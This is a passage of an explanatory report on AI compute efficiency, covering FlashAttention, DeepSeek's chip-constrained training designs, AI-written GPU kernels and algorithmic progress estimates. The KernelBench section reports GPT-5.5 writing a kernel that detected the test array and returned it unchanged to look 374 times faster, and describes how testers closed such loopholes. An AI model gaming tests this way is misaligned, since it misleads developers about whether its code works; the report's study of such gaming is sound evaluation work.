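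The gain from a faster attention kernel depends heavily on the length of the text. Consider a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers, and 32 heads of 128 numbers each. With causal attention over 8,192 tokens, computing attention scores and weighted averages takes 12% of the FLOP in the forward pass. If all the work initially runs at the same utilization, a kernel that makes this part 1.3 times as fast speeds up the model by 3%. At 131,072 tokens, this part takes 68% of the FLOP, and the same kernel speeds up the model by 19%.

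Hu's experiments with 4-bit formats show a similar difference. One kernel made the forward pass of attention up to 2.13 times as fast as a 16-bit version, but a different kernel, designed for training, made a complete update of a model with 8 billion weights at most 1.14 times as fast. When Hu also used 4 bits for the softmax shares and values, every training run diverged.

If attention takes 12% of a run's time, the 3.1% improvement for causal attention shortens the run by less than half a percent. That would still save about $1.5 million in the earlier example of 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days.

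Few operations get this much expert attention. Version 4 had six authors from six universities and companies, including NVIDIA, and Dao worked on all four versions. A researcher who invents an unusual operation can't expect such a team to rewrite it for every new chip.

FlashAttention also made it harder for alternatives to exact attention to compete. When Dao and colleagues compared version 1 with approximate methods, none was faster on texts of up to 512 tokens, and some began to overtake it only beyond about 1,000. Later versions made exact attention several times faster. Variants that resemble attention can now build on version 4, but an operation with a different structure needs its own kernels.

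## DeepSeek-V3: a model designed around restricted chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek designed its language model DeepSeek-V3 around NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with deliberately slow links to other chips. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of fast AI chips with links of 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the H800, which stayed below the limit, until the US tightened the rules a year later.

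*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains how the restricted H800 differs from the H100. The links between H800s in a server carry 400 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI, but its peak 16-bit speed is the same.

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers. Each GPU had a network card that could send 50 GB/s to other servers. The network design allowed for 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

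Slow links hurt tensor parallelism most. In the earlier example of a model with 121 billion weights, tensor-parallel traffic took 0.15 seconds per step on H100s. It would take 0.42 seconds on H800s, whose links achieve 160 GB/s each way in practice. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism. It divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs.

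### A smaller cache for each user

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for each token.

DeepSeek-V3's attention layers save memory when the model generates text. Ordinary attention with 128 heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer's KV cache. DeepSeek-V3 instead compresses the keys and values into 512 numbers and stores another 64 that carry the token's position. Learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads from the 512 numbers.

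Over 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 KB per token in 16-bit format, while Llama 3.1 405B's takes 516 KB. A text of 32,000 tokens therefore takes 2.2 GB instead of 16.5 GB. DeepSeek had already used this method in its previous model, V2. The method addresses the memory wall, which affects the H100 as well as the H800.

### Experts on at most four servers

Each mixture-of-experts layer in the model has 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them, plus a separate expert that processes every token. The 256 experts sit on eight servers, 32 on each. In the worst case, a token's eight experts are all on different servers, and its data has to cross the slow network eight times.

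DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The model scores the experts for each token, adds up the two best scores on each server, and picks the four servers with the highest totals. The token's data travels once to each chosen server and then over the faster internal links to the GPUs that hold its experts. The limit halves the worst-case traffic between servers. If the model chose experts at random, they would span an average of 5.3 servers, so the typical reduction is closer to a quarter.

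The limit could make the model worse, since it sometimes rules out an expert the model would otherwise have used. DeepSeek says it checked the effect on accuracy, but it published comparisons only for other design choices.

Experts also need to receive roughly equal numbers of tokens, or some GPUs sit idle while those with popular experts finish. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model less accurate. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts are selected, not how much weight their outputs receive.

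### Training in 8 bits

The H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers cover a much smaller range. Programs normally multiply a whole matrix by one scaling factor so that its largest entry fits. A single extreme value can then push the small entries toward zero.

DeepSeek used many scaling factors instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. Each block of 128 × 128 weights has its own factor, and so does each group of 128 numbers in a token's data, so a token's 7,168 numbers have 56 factors. An extreme value therefore affects only the numbers that share its factor.

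The chip itself caused a second problem. When the H800's tensor cores add up products of 8-bit numbers, they keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the partial sum to the ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and continues the addition there in 32 bits. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the tensor cores busy.

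Attention, the choice of experts and a few other sensitive operations stayed in 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, on roughly a trillion tokens each. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

Zhao and colleagues dropped another number format because of the hardware, a small, well-documented case of the hardware lottery. The format stores the logarithms of numbers, and in tests on models with about 7 billion weights it was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats. But the GPU computes logarithms and exponentials slowly, and converting the numbers during communication would have added 50 to 100% to the time. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to build the conversion into hardware.

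### Hiding the communication

Even with the limit of four servers, sending tokens to their experts took about as long as the arithmetic. Doing one after the other would have left the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to overlap communication with computation. It pairs a microbatch on its forward pass with another on its backward pass and divides the work on each into attention, sending data to the experts, expert calculations, and returning the results. While one microbatch's data is moving between GPUs, the GPU computes on the other. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU has to hold two sets of weights. This takes little extra memory because the experts make up most of the model and are spread over many GPUs.

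The communication also needs processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors for sending, forwarding and receiving data. In the code for this, its engineers used custom PTX instructions, one level below CUDA, and tuned the size of each transfer. These changes left more of the shared cache for the calculations.

PTX belongs to NVIDIA and runs only on its GPUs, so this part of the code tied DeepSeek more closely to NVIDIA, although news reports in early 2025 described the use of PTX as bypassing CUDA.

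### Measured gains and claims

DeepSeek reports the effect of some methods more thoroughly than others:

| Method | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | Cache about a seventh the size of Llama 3.1 405B's | Follows from the design |
| At most four servers per token | Half the worst-case network traffic | Calculation |
| 8-bit training | Up to twice the arithmetic speed | Theoretical peak |
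| DualPipe | Nearly all communication hidden | Timings of V3's training, without a run on another schedule |
| Reserved multiprocessors and PTX | Full use of the links with 20 multiprocessors | DeepSeek's statement, with no separate figure for PTX |
| Predicting one extra token | Text generation 1.8 times as fast | Measured in use |

Zhao and colleagues timed a training step at 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when GPUs were idle in the pipeline. They calculate that the GPUs reached 39 to 44% of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how they count the attention arithmetic. Most of the matrix multiplications ran in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high, so the GPUs ran at a smaller share of their actual limit.

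A rough comparison with Meta suggests that 8-bit arithmetic, DualPipe and PTX together brought DeepSeek only slightly above Meta's speed per GPU. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 trained on a similar amount of text in 2.8 million H800-hours, an eleventh as many. Nearly all of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3 needing about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

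That was still a considerable achievement, because a mixture-of-experts model can easily lose its savings to the time chips spend communicating. DeepSeek's tenfold saving came mainly from the model's design, and low-level programming helped preserve it. It is not known how much PTX contributed, but the published figures give no reason to think it was the main factor.

### What $5.6 million paid for

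Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. The main training run used 2.664 million of them and lasted less than two months. Extending the model to longer texts used another 119,000, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason, used 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that this total leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. A rental price also doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on staff or on buying the cluster. At a round figure of $30,000 each, 2,048 GPUs would cost $61 million. The network would add about $9 million at Zhao and colleagues' estimate of $4,390 per GPU, which is 40% less than for a conventional three-layer design. DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from a model in its R1 series, whose development the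 total does not cover.

The figure is useful for estimating the cost of repeating the final training run with a known training recipe. A company that had to develop the recipe itself would spend much more.

### What DeepSeek asks of chip makers

DeepSeek first asked for a separate processor to handle communication, which would free the 20 multiprocessors reserved for that work and let the H800 do up to 18% more arithmetic. It also wanted tensor cores that add 8-bit products more precisely and apply the scaling factors themselves. NVIDIA had already announced tensor cores with built-in scaling for Blackwell. DeepSeek also asked for hardware that converts numbers to 8 bits as it loads them from slow memory. Its program had to read the numbers from that memory, write them back in 8 bits and read them again.

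Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much faster DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if the links between GPUs were faster. At 50 GB/s, sending tokens to experts and back limits the model to 67 tokens a second for each user. At 900 GB/s each way, the speed of the links in NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell system, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures assume ideal conditions, and nobody has tested them. The first would also apply to H100s with the same network cards.

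*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on DeepSeek's next major model, makes a more specific request. It calculates that 1 GB/s of link bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of expert arithmetic, and advises chip makers not to devote silicon to more. By that ratio, the H100's links inside a server, at 450 GB/s each way, can keep up with its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The H800's 200 GB/s can support only about 1,200 trillion, so the export rule left it with too little bandwidth to hide communication at that peak.

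### DeepSeek-V4

Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, which it trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, and V3.2, which needs less computation for attention on long texts. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, this model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs.

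For V4, DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work, then removed the limit on how many servers a token's experts can occupy. V4 processes experts in small groups, called waves. While the GPU calculates for one wave, it sends data for the next and returns results from the previous one, all in one kernel. On text generation and similar work, this was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as DeepSeek's baselines without the combined kernel.

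The company also wrote most of V4's special kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language than CUDA. This let engineers try new kinds of attention quickly, and they report speeds competitive with handwritten CUDA.

### Moving to Huawei

DeepSeek tested the combined kernel on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as NVIDIA's. Running a finished model on Ascend has proved much easier than training one. In August 2025, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but returned to NVIDIA's for training after persistent technical problems.

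Training on Ascend made some progress in 2026. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper on post-training the V4 models on Ascend, followed in July. Post-training took only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, so it is a much smaller test than training a model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training.

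On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report of the plan, again from unnamed sources. If DeepSeek completes V5 training on Ascend chips, that will be far stronger evidence than the post-training project.

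Better software won't remove every constraint. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specification, so the company sells the weaker ones in slower versions of the chip.

### Did scarcity help?

Export controls may have forced DeepSeek to become efficient. This explanation fits the communication methods best, since slow links made tensor parallelism unattractive and gave DeepSeek a strong reason to overlap data transfers with arithmetic. But these methods largely recovered speed that the H100's links would have provided with less effort.

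The mixture of experts, compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic save more, including on unrestricted chips. Mistral, a French company that can buy NVIDIA's best GPUs, trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s in 2025 with an architecture very similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including compressed attention. Meta trained its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit arithmetic, although it may have chosen this independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their models for outsiders to tell what they adopted.

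DeepSeek's statements mostly support the other reading, that the shortage held the company back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. A year later, the company wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the model's knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

The size of DeepSeek's training runs is further evidence of this. Assuming 6 FLOP per weight used per token, V4's main run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out the year before, is 50 times higher than V4's figure, though it also includes reinforcement learning.

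*DeepSeek-V4* puts the model three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A lag of months is small for a company with so much less compute, and DeepSeek's efficiency probably helped. Having less compute may well have made DeepSeek look harder for ways to save it, but the company publishes most of what it finds, and competitors can use the same methods on far larger clusters.

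## GPU code written by AI

FlashAttention and DeepSeek's communication code each depended on a few people who can program a GPU at its lowest level. If a language model could write equally fast code for a few dollars, researchers would no longer have to choose between code that is easy to write and code that runs fast. They could describe an operation in Python, have the model write the kernel, and repeat this for every new chip. Models can already write working kernels, but how fast they look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

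### KernelBench and its loopholes

Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford released KernelBench in early 2025 to measure how well language models write kernels. Each of its 250 tasks is a PyTorch program that the model has to replace with faster code. A hundred tasks are single operations such as softmax, another hundred chain several operations, and fifty are complete networks. The main measure is the share of tasks on which the model's code gives correct results and runs faster than PyTorch. In the first tests, the best models managed this on less than 20% of tasks.

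That result is long out of date. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven newer models on an H200, with five attempts at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules, but only 0.88 times as fast after two changes to the test.

The larger change was to PyTorch's settings. KernelBench uses 32-bit numbers, and PyTorch normally multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary units. One line of code lets it use the tensor cores instead. These round the inputs to a 19-bit format called TF32 and can be up to eight times as fast. A model could appear to beat PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's library with this setting switched on, so Zhang and colleagues switched it on for PyTorch too. On the chained operations, this alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88.

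They also tested the kernels on new inputs, because some kernels exploited the original ones. KernelBench fills its test arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is AlexNet's activation function, which sets negative values to zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test array and returned the array unchanged, which is correct only if no number is negative. The kernel seemed to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The averages here are geometric means (the nth root of the product of n speedups), and one such result raises the average of 100 tasks by 6%.

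Zhang and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that failed on any of these versions. On single operations, this check lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer PyTorch setting lowered it further to 0.90.

Even with an average speedup below 1, GPT-5.5's code beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and a developer can keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. The results also depend on the number format. In 16-bit format, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5's code for chained operations was 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch because it fused them. But Zhang and colleagues ran PyTorch without its compiler, which can also fuse operations, so developers could get some of that gain by adding one line of code to turn it on.

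### From single kernels to whole models

The models in that test had to write each kernel in one attempt. Agents, which can compile, time and revise their code, do much better on single kernels. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first published in May, has 384 tasks drawn from 47 real models, ranging from single operations to complete models. It compares the agents' code with the kernels in production software such as vLLM instead of with ordinary PyTorch code.

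Oliaro and colleagues tested five agents on a B200, with 132 kernel tasks and 11 complete models. Three of the agents typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each operation. In isolation, four of the five produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production code, depending on the agent and the size of the task. The gains shrank when the kernels went into complete models:

| Agent | Speed on whole layers, in isolation | Speed of complete models | Models that worked, out of 11 |
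|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.5× | 1.15× | 7 |
| Claude Code | 4.7× | 1.09× | 6 |
| KDA | 3.1× | 1.13× | 11 |
| Codex | 2.9× | 0.96× | 5 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 0.98× | 9 |

In a second test, the agents wrote kernels for larger parts by building on their own finished kernels for smaller ones. AKO achieved the best average for complete models, 1.25.

Amdahl's law can account for a drop of this size. If a kernel is 6.6 times as fast as the code it replaces, and that code took 24% of the running time, the whole job becomes 1.26 times as fast. An infinitely fast kernel would make it 1.32 times as fast. The 24% is illustrative, but the results for individual models follow the same pattern. YOLOv10, an image recognition model in which the new kernels replaced most of the work, became up to 2.2 times as fast, while language models stayed within 6% of their production speed.

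Many kernels also stopped working once they were part of a model. When all of an agent's winning kernels were installed in a model, the model ran correctly without changes in only 22 of 110 attempts. To get the speeds in the table, Oliaro and colleagues had to find and remove the kernels that caused failures. Most of these either conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on array sizes that the isolated tests had not covered. Others passed every isolated test but ruined the model's output, including some that made an image generator produce only textures. Of 71 successful kernels for whole layers, 26 gave wrong results once the same agent's kernels for smaller operations were running too.

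Better checking seems to help a lot. KDA runs the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds planning and review stages. Its kernels for whole layers were slower in isolation, but it was the only agent whose kernels worked in all 11 models.

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why one kernel was faster on its own but slowed down the model. In the isolated test, a convolution had to fetch its input from slow memory, and an agent found a quicker way to do so. In the model, the previous layer had just left that input in the cache, so there was no slow fetch to improve. The paper's own system therefore accepts a kernel only after timing it inside the complete model.

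This method made ten language models on average 3.9 times as fast on an A100 and 7.0 times as fast on an H100. These gains are for complete models and far exceed any in FastKernels, but the baseline was PyTorch running one operation at a time, not tuned production software. The largest gain, a factor of 33, was on a small Mamba model running without its handwritten kernels. Llama-2-13B, a transformer, became only 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast.

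### Strong and weak competition

Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, show how much the competing code matters within a single set of tests. They asked agents to speed up CPU kernels for Arm processors, with 40 chances to compile, test or inspect the code. The table gives the best agent's average speed relative to four sets of existing kernels:

| Existing code | Best agent's relative speed |
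|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for image networks | 2.74× |
| llama.cpp, a program that runs language models | 1.95× |
| SIMD Loops, a collection of kernels from Arm | 1.56× |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned library | 0.70× |

The ncnn kernels use an older instruction set than the agents were allowed to use, which may explain part of that gain. The agents fell behind only KleidiAI, whose programmers work for the company that designs the instructions. In a test, two complete language models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast with AI-written kernels as they did in llama.cpp.

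The same agents' code was far slower than the experts' when it used Arm's newest matrix instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that such instructions are rare in the models' training data. This weakness would limit how much AI can shorten the wait for good software on a new chip, since there are few existing programs for the models to learn from.

Less common chips cause similar problems. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) tested agents on writing Triton kernels for the same 110 operations on six companies' hardware. One agent, AutoKernel, wrote correct code for 87% of them on NVIDIA's chip but only 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. In another test, on an NVIDIA A100, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct replacements for 94% of a set of cuBLAS routines, but they ran at about half the speed of NVIDIA's versions.

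### What the developers report

AI companies have published larger claims about their own systems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google used it to improve the rule that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel on its TPUs. The company reported that the kernel ran 23% faster on average and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%. Google already relied on this code, which makes these gains more impressive than larger ones over unoptimized code.

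Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. The program runs on a CPU and must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

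The starting program is the same each time, so the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is good evidence that the models improved. It is much weaker evidence of how far AI could speed up the training of a leading model. A 52-fold gain removes 98% of the running time, which is possible only if the original program wasted nearly all of it. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at about 40% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, so software that did the same arithmetic in the same number format could make such a run at most 2.5 times as fast.

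Google and Anthropic reported results for their own models, and outsiders have not been able to repeat the tests. Independent benchmarks have a different weakness, since their code is often public and models can learn from it.

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI to help port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The port suggests that a team can change the language of a large program with much less labor than before. It doesn't show that AI can make slow programs fast, because both languages compile to fast machine code. Translation is a favorable case for AI, because the old program defines what the new one should do, and programmers can run the same tests on both. Anthropic owns Bun, so this result also comes from inside an AI company.

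### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and on single kernels it is clearly better than the models before it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, chose 26 operations for which experts had found a better algorithm or a better way to move the data. Five models wrote Triton kernels for them on a B200, each with up to 350 rounds of work per task. In a second set of runs, the models also received notes that explained the experts' design but contained none of their code. With the experts' own kernels at 100%, the average speeds were:

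| Model | On its own | With design notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

(GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 failed some tasks, and the scoring counts each failure as a slow kernel.)

One of the operations comes from Muon, a method for updating weights that processes each weight matrix as a whole. The direct program updates a matrix of 4,096 × 11,008 numbers five times. The notes explain how to do most of that work on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and apply the result to the large matrix only twice. Expert knowledge like this helped even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, whose kernels became 24% faster on average.

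GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts may be partly due to how the test was set up. GPT-6 Astra had the exact array sizes in advance and could tune its code for them, while a library kernel usually has to handle many sizes. Li and colleagues also timed the kernels in isolation, and the FastKernels results suggest that the lead would be much smaller in a complete model.

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do the job of Triton's compiler by translating finished Triton kernels directly into PTX. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 had reached 73% of the speed of the compiler's code and GPT-5.6 Sol 97%. GPT-6 Astra was the first to match the compiler's speed. Across 22 kernels, GPT-6 Astra's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the compiler's.

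For attention on a B200, the best of five AI attempts was 1.37 times as fast as Triton, and the average was 1.24 times as fast. FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel on the same chip. The best human attention code was probably still faster, though the comparison is rough because the two results used different Triton kernels.

### Cheap kernels and expensive checks

These kernels cost little to generate. Costa and colleagues usually spent less than $1.50 on a simple operation and $5 to $12 on a convolution or matrix multiplication. The specialized agents in KernelGenBench used about 5 million tokens for each operation they solved, or roughly $7 at the average price Zang and colleagues paid.

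At such prices, even small jobs can be worth optimizing. In the earlier example of eight GPUs costing $384 for a day, a $15 kernel pays for itself if it cuts the running time by 4%. But someone has to check that the kernel works. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, half an hour of checking costs about $250, many times more than the kernel. A mistake that the engineer misses could spoil the experiment.

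Software can do some of the checking. A verifier called Volta works out symbolically what a PTX program computes and tries to prove that it matches the original. When Costa and colleagues accepted only kernels that the original Volta could verify, much of the speed disappeared, because it did not support the B200's newest instructions:

| 16-bit kernel on a B200 | With proof | With numerical tests only |
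|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24× | 1.03× |
| Attention | 0.78× | 1.37× |
| Convolution | 0.77× | 1.35× |

They then extended Volta to cover many of those instructions. The new version could verify ten of their twelve common kernels and six of ten from recent papers. The extension took about 18,000 lines of code, and an error in any of them could invalidate a proof. Volta also treats numbers as if they had unlimited precision, so developers still need numerical tests to find rounding errors. Like compilers, the verifier will need updating for each generation of chips.

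Experts have already tuned standard operations, so AI has reduced the effort of writing kernels for them more than it has sped up finished systems.

Researchers with an unusual idea have more to gain from AI-written kernels, because their only alternative is often slow PyTorch code, as it was for Mamba before Gu and Dao wrote kernels for it. Beating slow PyTorch code is weak evidence that AI can beat experts, but it still helps these researchers. In several of Zeng and colleagues' tests, AI-written kernels for Mamba layers came close to the handwritten ones or beat them. The models may have learned from Gu and Dao's public code, so a new operation could be harder.

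An AI-written kernel can be useful in research even if it is slower than an expert's. If it runs at half the speed of the expert's kernel, and the researcher's existing code runs at an eighth, the researcher can test four times as many variants of an idea in the same time.

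## Algorithms, data or compute: where the efficiency gains came from

A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time. Researchers can also look for methods that get the same result with less arithmetic, and those savings carry over to other chips. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the factor f is usually called the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Forecasters often multiply this gain by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute". A laboratory that uses ten times as much compute as before, with methods twice as efficient, has twenty times the effective compute.

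That multiplication is valid only if f is the same for small and large training runs. If a method saves half the compute in a small run and 99% in a large one, part of its gain in the large run comes from the larger compute budget. Much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress is about how often this happens.

### Eleven years of language models

Many later estimates start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text datasets. For 231 models, they had the publication date, the number of weights, the amount of training data and the loss. Loss measures prediction error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 27.

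They started from the scaling law in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts the loss L of a model with N weights and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra weights and data. They treated a model published t years after a reference date as having N·e^(at) weights and D·e^(bt) tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

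The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 times a year down to 1.8. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times. (Later papers often attach the same figure to 2012–2023.)

Over the same period, the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold, so compute contributed more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues checked this with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Larger models and more data account for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 RNN to GPT-3, and 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Across all their comparisons, the share due to added compute ranged from 60% to 95%.

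Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000-fold gain literally. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Researchers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The preferred fit also assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Versions of the fit without this assumption predicted the data about equally well, so it is unclear whether the assumption holds.

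### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain on its own |
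|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of the weight updates | under 1.05× |

These gains are modest, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate results. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of RNN before 2017. The combined gain was 7.9 times, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

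A likely reason is that each component works well partly because of the others. An old component fits a new design poorly, so testing it there overstates how much it reduced performance in its original design. Adding up individual published improvements therefore tends to overestimate the total gain.

Gundlach and colleagues also used published estimates for gains they could not test themselves. These suggest gains of about 2 times from mixtures of experts, 3 times from better data and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains they did test gives a total of 76 times, which is still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

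### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at several sizes. For each design, they fitted the loss above a floor of 1.9 with a power law:

L − 1.9 = k/C^α

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To halve the loss above the floor, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 31,000 times for the LSTM and 1,700 times for the transformer. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

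The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already growing within the range of the experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. But the changes made to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the scaling exponent.

Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow equally fast. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the two rules perform almost equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but following the newer one saves a factor of 3.7 at 10²² FLOP. (They assume that developers really followed the older advice, which is unknown for many models.)

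For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older advice on model size | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

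The shares are based on logarithms because the gains multiply. The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total. The gain in the third row averages only 9% a year over eleven years.

The evidence for these numbers comes from very small models, with 1.6 to 29 million weights and texts of 128 tokens. The curves are extended to 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM. If the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 6,930 times, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses.

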